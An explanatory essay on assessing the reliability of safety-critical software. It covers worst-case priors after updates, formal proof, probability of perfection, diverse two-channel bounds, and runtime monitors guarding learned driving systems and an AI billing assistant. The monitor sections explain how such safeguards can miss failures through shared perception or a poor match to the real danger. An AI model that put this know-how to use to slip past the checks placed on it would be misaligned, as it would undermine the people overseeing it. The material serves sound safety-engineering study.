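The cautious rule for repaired software discards all the evidence from before an update. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to keep some of it. In one of their typical cases, a nuclear plant replaces its protection system with a new one that does the same job. The assessor knows the old system's record and has some confidence, but not certainty, that the new one is no worse.

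Suppose the assessor is 99% sure the old system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, and 90% sure the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case probability of failure is 0.11, because the worst case adds the 1% doubt about the old system to the 10% doubt about the comparison. Ten failure-free demands reduce this to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. The worst-case probability cannot fall below 0.001 unless the assessor also thinks the old system may have been perfect.

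Littlewood and colleagues show that the simpler approach of using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. If the old system may have been terrible, an improved version may still be bad, and a bad system is more likely to pass a test than a terrible one. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 demands without a failure is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Reusing the old distribution would give about a third of that.

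Zhao and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a self-driving car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain.

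The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the assessor started with a 90% prior belief that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers but has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

The imaginary fleet of 2,000 cars would need more than two weeks to cover 19 million miles and about 20 weeks to cover 170 million. If updates came every week, as Koopman warned they might, the fleet would never finish testing one version before the next arrived. To avoid this, the developer would need to be almost completely certain that each update is harmless.

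### When the failure records leave things out

A conservative method can still give an optimistic answer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025), researchers at Littlewood's university, describe the method's conservatism as relative. The least favourable prior for one claim may not be so for another, and the result also depends on the statistical model. They note earlier findings that even small departures from independence between tests can make a significant difference.

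*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) shows that missing detail in the data can have a similar effect. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. A detailed log records which of these happened, while a coarse one records only that the monitor failed.

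The two logs lead to the same conclusion if there are no failures, but they can lead to very different ones after a single failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. To recover the original confidence, the assessor would need roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions with the coarse log and about 10¹³ with the detailed log.

The detailed log requires more because a good monitor might almost never make that particular kind of mistake, so a single one would be strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If an assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make that mistake, no number of correct decisions could restore the original confidence. An assessor who uses the coarse log cannot see this possibility, and so may be too confident even with a conservative method. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every combination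 of failure types consistent with the log and using the lowest.

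## Can formal proof or a runtime safeguard support a stronger claim?

A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A mathematical proof can cover them all at once. It starts from a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and shows that the code satisfies it for every input the specification allows. A proof about every date in the calendar includes 29 February, which a tester can overlook. A proof also does not depend on a model of traffic, because a program that handles every situation correctly does so however often each one occurs.

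### What a proof leaves open

Littlewood and Strigini considered proof in 1993 and gave two reasons why it would not close the gap. One is that proofs can contain errors, because people make mistakes when they write proofs by hand and software that produces proofs can have faults. An assessor could try to estimate the chance that a proof is wrong, but would still not know what failure rate to assume if it is, since a program with a faulty proof may fail rarely or often.

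Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce the problem of mistakes in proofs, and machine checking does. A proof checker checks every step mechanically, so catching a mistake in the reasoning no longer depends on a human reader.

Their other, more fundamental reason was that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Rechecking the proof does not help, because every step may be correct even if the description is wrong. Engineers in other fields allow for such mismatches with safety margins, which software mostly lacks.

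*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a near-accident of this kind. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the "healthier" one could not transmit, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The rule for judging which computer was healthier was wrong, so a valid proof that the software followed it would not have prevented the failure. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this is typical, because critical aircraft software usually meets its detailed requirements and the faults are often in the requirements themselves.

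In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. By 2011, they accepted that the tools had improved and people had more experience with them. But they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor can't say how much confidence a proof deserves.

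Neural networks make the mismatch harder to avoid. Researchers can prove, for instance, that no sufficiently small change to a particular image will alter the label a network gives it, but such a proof does not show that the label is right. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, someone would first have to define in terms of pixels what an image of a pedestrian is, and developers train networks for this job because nobody can write that definition. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues noted that engineers could not prove the learned core of a self-driving car correct, despite intense research. Better tools may allow proofs about larger networks, but someone would still have to write the definition.

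### From a proof to a probability

More constructively, Littlewood and Strigini argued that proving the absence of bugs is evidence for a program's probability of perfection, meaning the probability that it will never fail. Engineers who do this work are trying to avoid failures altogether, so their success is little evidence of whether a program fails once in 10,000 hours or once in a million. In their view, standards that translate good practice directly into a failure rate confuse how reliable a system is with how sure anyone can be of its reliability. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Littlewood with the idea of a probability of perfection and describes it as a bridge between proofs of correctness and the probabilities that safety assessments need.

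A program is "perfect" in this narrow sense if it never causes the critical failure in question, however long it runs. It may still violate some minor requirement, and a program that meets every written requirement may be imperfect if the requirements are wrong. One way to understand the probability of imperfection is to imagine all the programs that the same developers might have written for the same problem using the same methods. The probability is the proportion of those programs that contain a critical fault.

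A modest probability that a system is perfect can support a claim about a very long period. An assessor who is 90% sure that an aircraft system is perfect can put the chance that it ever fails catastrophically at no more than one in ten. The aviation target allows about the same chance for a whole fleet over 30 years, but the assessor has not had to claim any failure rate. Unlike a failure rate, though, the assessor's claim doesn't limit how often the system fails if it is imperfect, so it might fail on its first flight and on many later ones.

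Testing can reduce this risk. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a reactor's protection system is perfect, and thinks that if it isn't, it will fail once in 1,000 demands. After 4,600 demands without a failure, the assessor should be 99.9% sure. If an imperfect system would fail only once in a billion demands, the same test would barely change the assessor's confidence, but the remaining doubt would matter much less.

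### A complex channel with a simple backup

Probability of perfection is most useful when either of a system's two channels can make it safe. At Sizewell B, the main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The hard-wired backup did much less and was far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby asked what an assessor could claim for such a pair.

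If two ordinary channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities to get one in a million for both failing together gives the wrong answer. Experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because the teams make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each then has a failure probability of 10⁻³. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the naive figure. In general the probability is

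p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B measure how difficult each demand is for each channel, and the covariance measures how far the difficulties coincide. Assessors rarely know the covariance and have no easy way to estimate it.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different claim about the simple channel. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system is safe if A works or B is perfect, so it can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. They then assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. This gives

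P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= p_A × p_B

The last step works because imperfection is a property of B as a whole. If B fails on a particular demand, this suggests that the demand is difficult and that A may fail too. But an assessor who learns only that B has a fault somewhere learns nothing about this demand, so if p_A is known, the chance that A fails is still p_A.

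If A's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁴ and B has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the bound on the whole system's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. Showing by testing that A meets 10⁻⁴, with 99% classical confidence, takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. Showing in the same way that the whole system meets 10⁻⁷ would take about 46 million.

The 10⁻⁷ is an average over what B might turn out to be. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the system never fails, and in the remaining case it may be no better than A alone. The reduction in testing therefore depends on the evidence for B. Littlewood and Rushby considered probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing them. An assessor whose only evidence was the method's track record would need 998 previous systems, all of them perfect, to reach 10⁻³ by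 the earlier formula. The claim is also fragile. If the final tests or checks find a single critical fault in B, Littlewood and Rushby require the developer to replace the whole channel.

### Doubts that affect both channels

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor is unsure of both, and the doubts may be connected. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developers misunderstood what the system was for. If they did, A fails on 1% of demands and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, both channels are flawless. The averages are 10⁻⁴ for A and 10⁻³ for B, as before. But the average of the product is 1% × 1% × 10%, or 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the 10⁻⁷ that comes from multiplying the averages.

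Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the shared doubt into one number, C. They assume that with probability C the whole system is certain to fail, and that the assessor's remaining doubts about the channels are independent. The bound is then

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for the two channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the lowest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for faults common to several channels. This number soon dominates the result:

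| Channel A fails | Channel B is imperfect | Product | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

The top row is Littlewood and Rushby's own example, and the next comes from a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. From the top row to the bottom, the product falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bound only halves. Littlewood and Rushby thought the true chance of a shared fault might be as low as 10⁻⁷ and chose a larger number to be safe. But they accepted that their result could be read as a warning against claims of ultra-high dependability.

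*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, gives a bound that holds even if the doubts are not independent. The rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule sets no limit on the failure probability in the remaining 15% of the assessor's belief. In the worst case that probability is 1, which makes the system's average failure probability about 0.15.

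*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) later questioned the assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does. Suppose an assessor keeps that assumption and records each channel's results separately. If A fails once in a test and B handles the demand correctly, the assessor must conclude that B is perfect, because an imperfect B would have failed too. In Popov's example, the assessor begins with only 50% confidence that B is perfect, sees one failure of A in 5,000 demands, and concludes that the system can never fail.

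Popov, who works at Littlewood's research centre and received his comments on a draft, calls this result implausible. The bound still holds, because assuming the worst about B can only make it more cautious. The problem arises when an assessor treats that assumption as a description of B and uses it to learn from the system's record. It is safer to assess each channel on its own evidence before applying the bound. Popov thinks other ways of combining perfection with cautious assessment might also avoid the problem.

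### Monitors and false alarms

A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extended their result to a runtime monitor, which watches the main system and raises an alarm so that something else can take over. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

M + F_A × P_B

where F_A is the main system's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in anything they share, such as sensors.

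If the main system fails dangerously once in a million hours and P_B is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation target. Supporting that failure rate for the main system with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 copies could complete in just over six months. This is the most promising route to such a number, provided that M is smaller still. Littlewood and Rushby thought good design could achieve this, because a monitor can check a simple safety property that has little in common with the main system's requirements. For the A340, they suggested monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Software can generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the property.

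A monitor can also act when it shouldn't. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

If false alarms are this dangerous, the monitor needs much stronger evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest, for example, that its probability of imperfection with respect to false alarms might need to be 10⁻⁶. If tests showed that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, about 10⁻³ could be enough. Making alarms easier to ignore is also risky. The A340 had a separate low-fuel alarm, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false warnings.

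Neither figure would have helped on the A300, because the monitor did what its designers specified. A high roll rate is a good indicator of faulty data in normal flight but a poor one in a stall. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a monitored property matches the real danger depends on the situation, so an assessor has to treat the match as a matter of reliability and cannot claim perfection for it.

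### When the monitor has to see

The obvious design for a self-driving car combines a learned driving system with a simple monitor that can stop the car. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such monitors could work without machine learning, so that engineers could verify them by conventional methods.

Part of a runtime safeguard can be easy to verify. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, plus 10 more if the brakes take half a second to respond. A monitor that compares this distance with the gap ahead needs only a few lines of code, and a proof can cover every speed and gap.

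But the monitor also needs an estimate of the gap. If that estimate comes from the same learned perception software that the driving system uses, both will miss any pedestrian the software misses. That failure belongs in M. If it happens once in 100,000 hours, the bound cannot fall below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however thoroughly anyone has verified the braking rule.

Giving the monitor its own sensors and learned software removes the shared component, but then nobody can plausibly claim that the monitor is perfect. The car now has two fallible channels, and darkness, heavy rain or an unusual obstacle may be difficult for both, so the assessor again needs the covariance. A radar that detects solid objects without classifying them may do better, but it can mistake a harmless object for a dangerous one and make the car brake suddenly, which is not safe on a motorway.

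One advantage of a verified monitor over test mileage is that its proof still holds after updates to the rest of the car, as long as the monitor itself has not changed. But an update may change the driving system's failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues point out that as the learned core changes, so does the set of failures the monitor has to catch. Under Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the new version still needs testing, but only to the more modest level required of channel A.

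In their 2024 paper on the dependability of AI, Bloomfield and Rushby favour this kind of design, in which simpler, conventionally engineered components guard the learned ones. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the guard needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, as on a road. In such cases they recommend placing less trust in each learned part, for example by using several different ones and limiting each to narrowly defined conditions.

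On their account, a simple, verifiable monitor is possible when the danger can be stated precisely and the monitor can get the facts it needs without relying on AI. Some failures of the customer-support assistant that answers billing questions meet these conditions. A few lines of conventional code could block any refund above a fixed limit, or stop the assistant from retrieving an account that does not belong to the logged-in customer. No comparably simple rule can recognize materially wrong advice, so the company would still have to rely mainly on testing the assistant for that failure.
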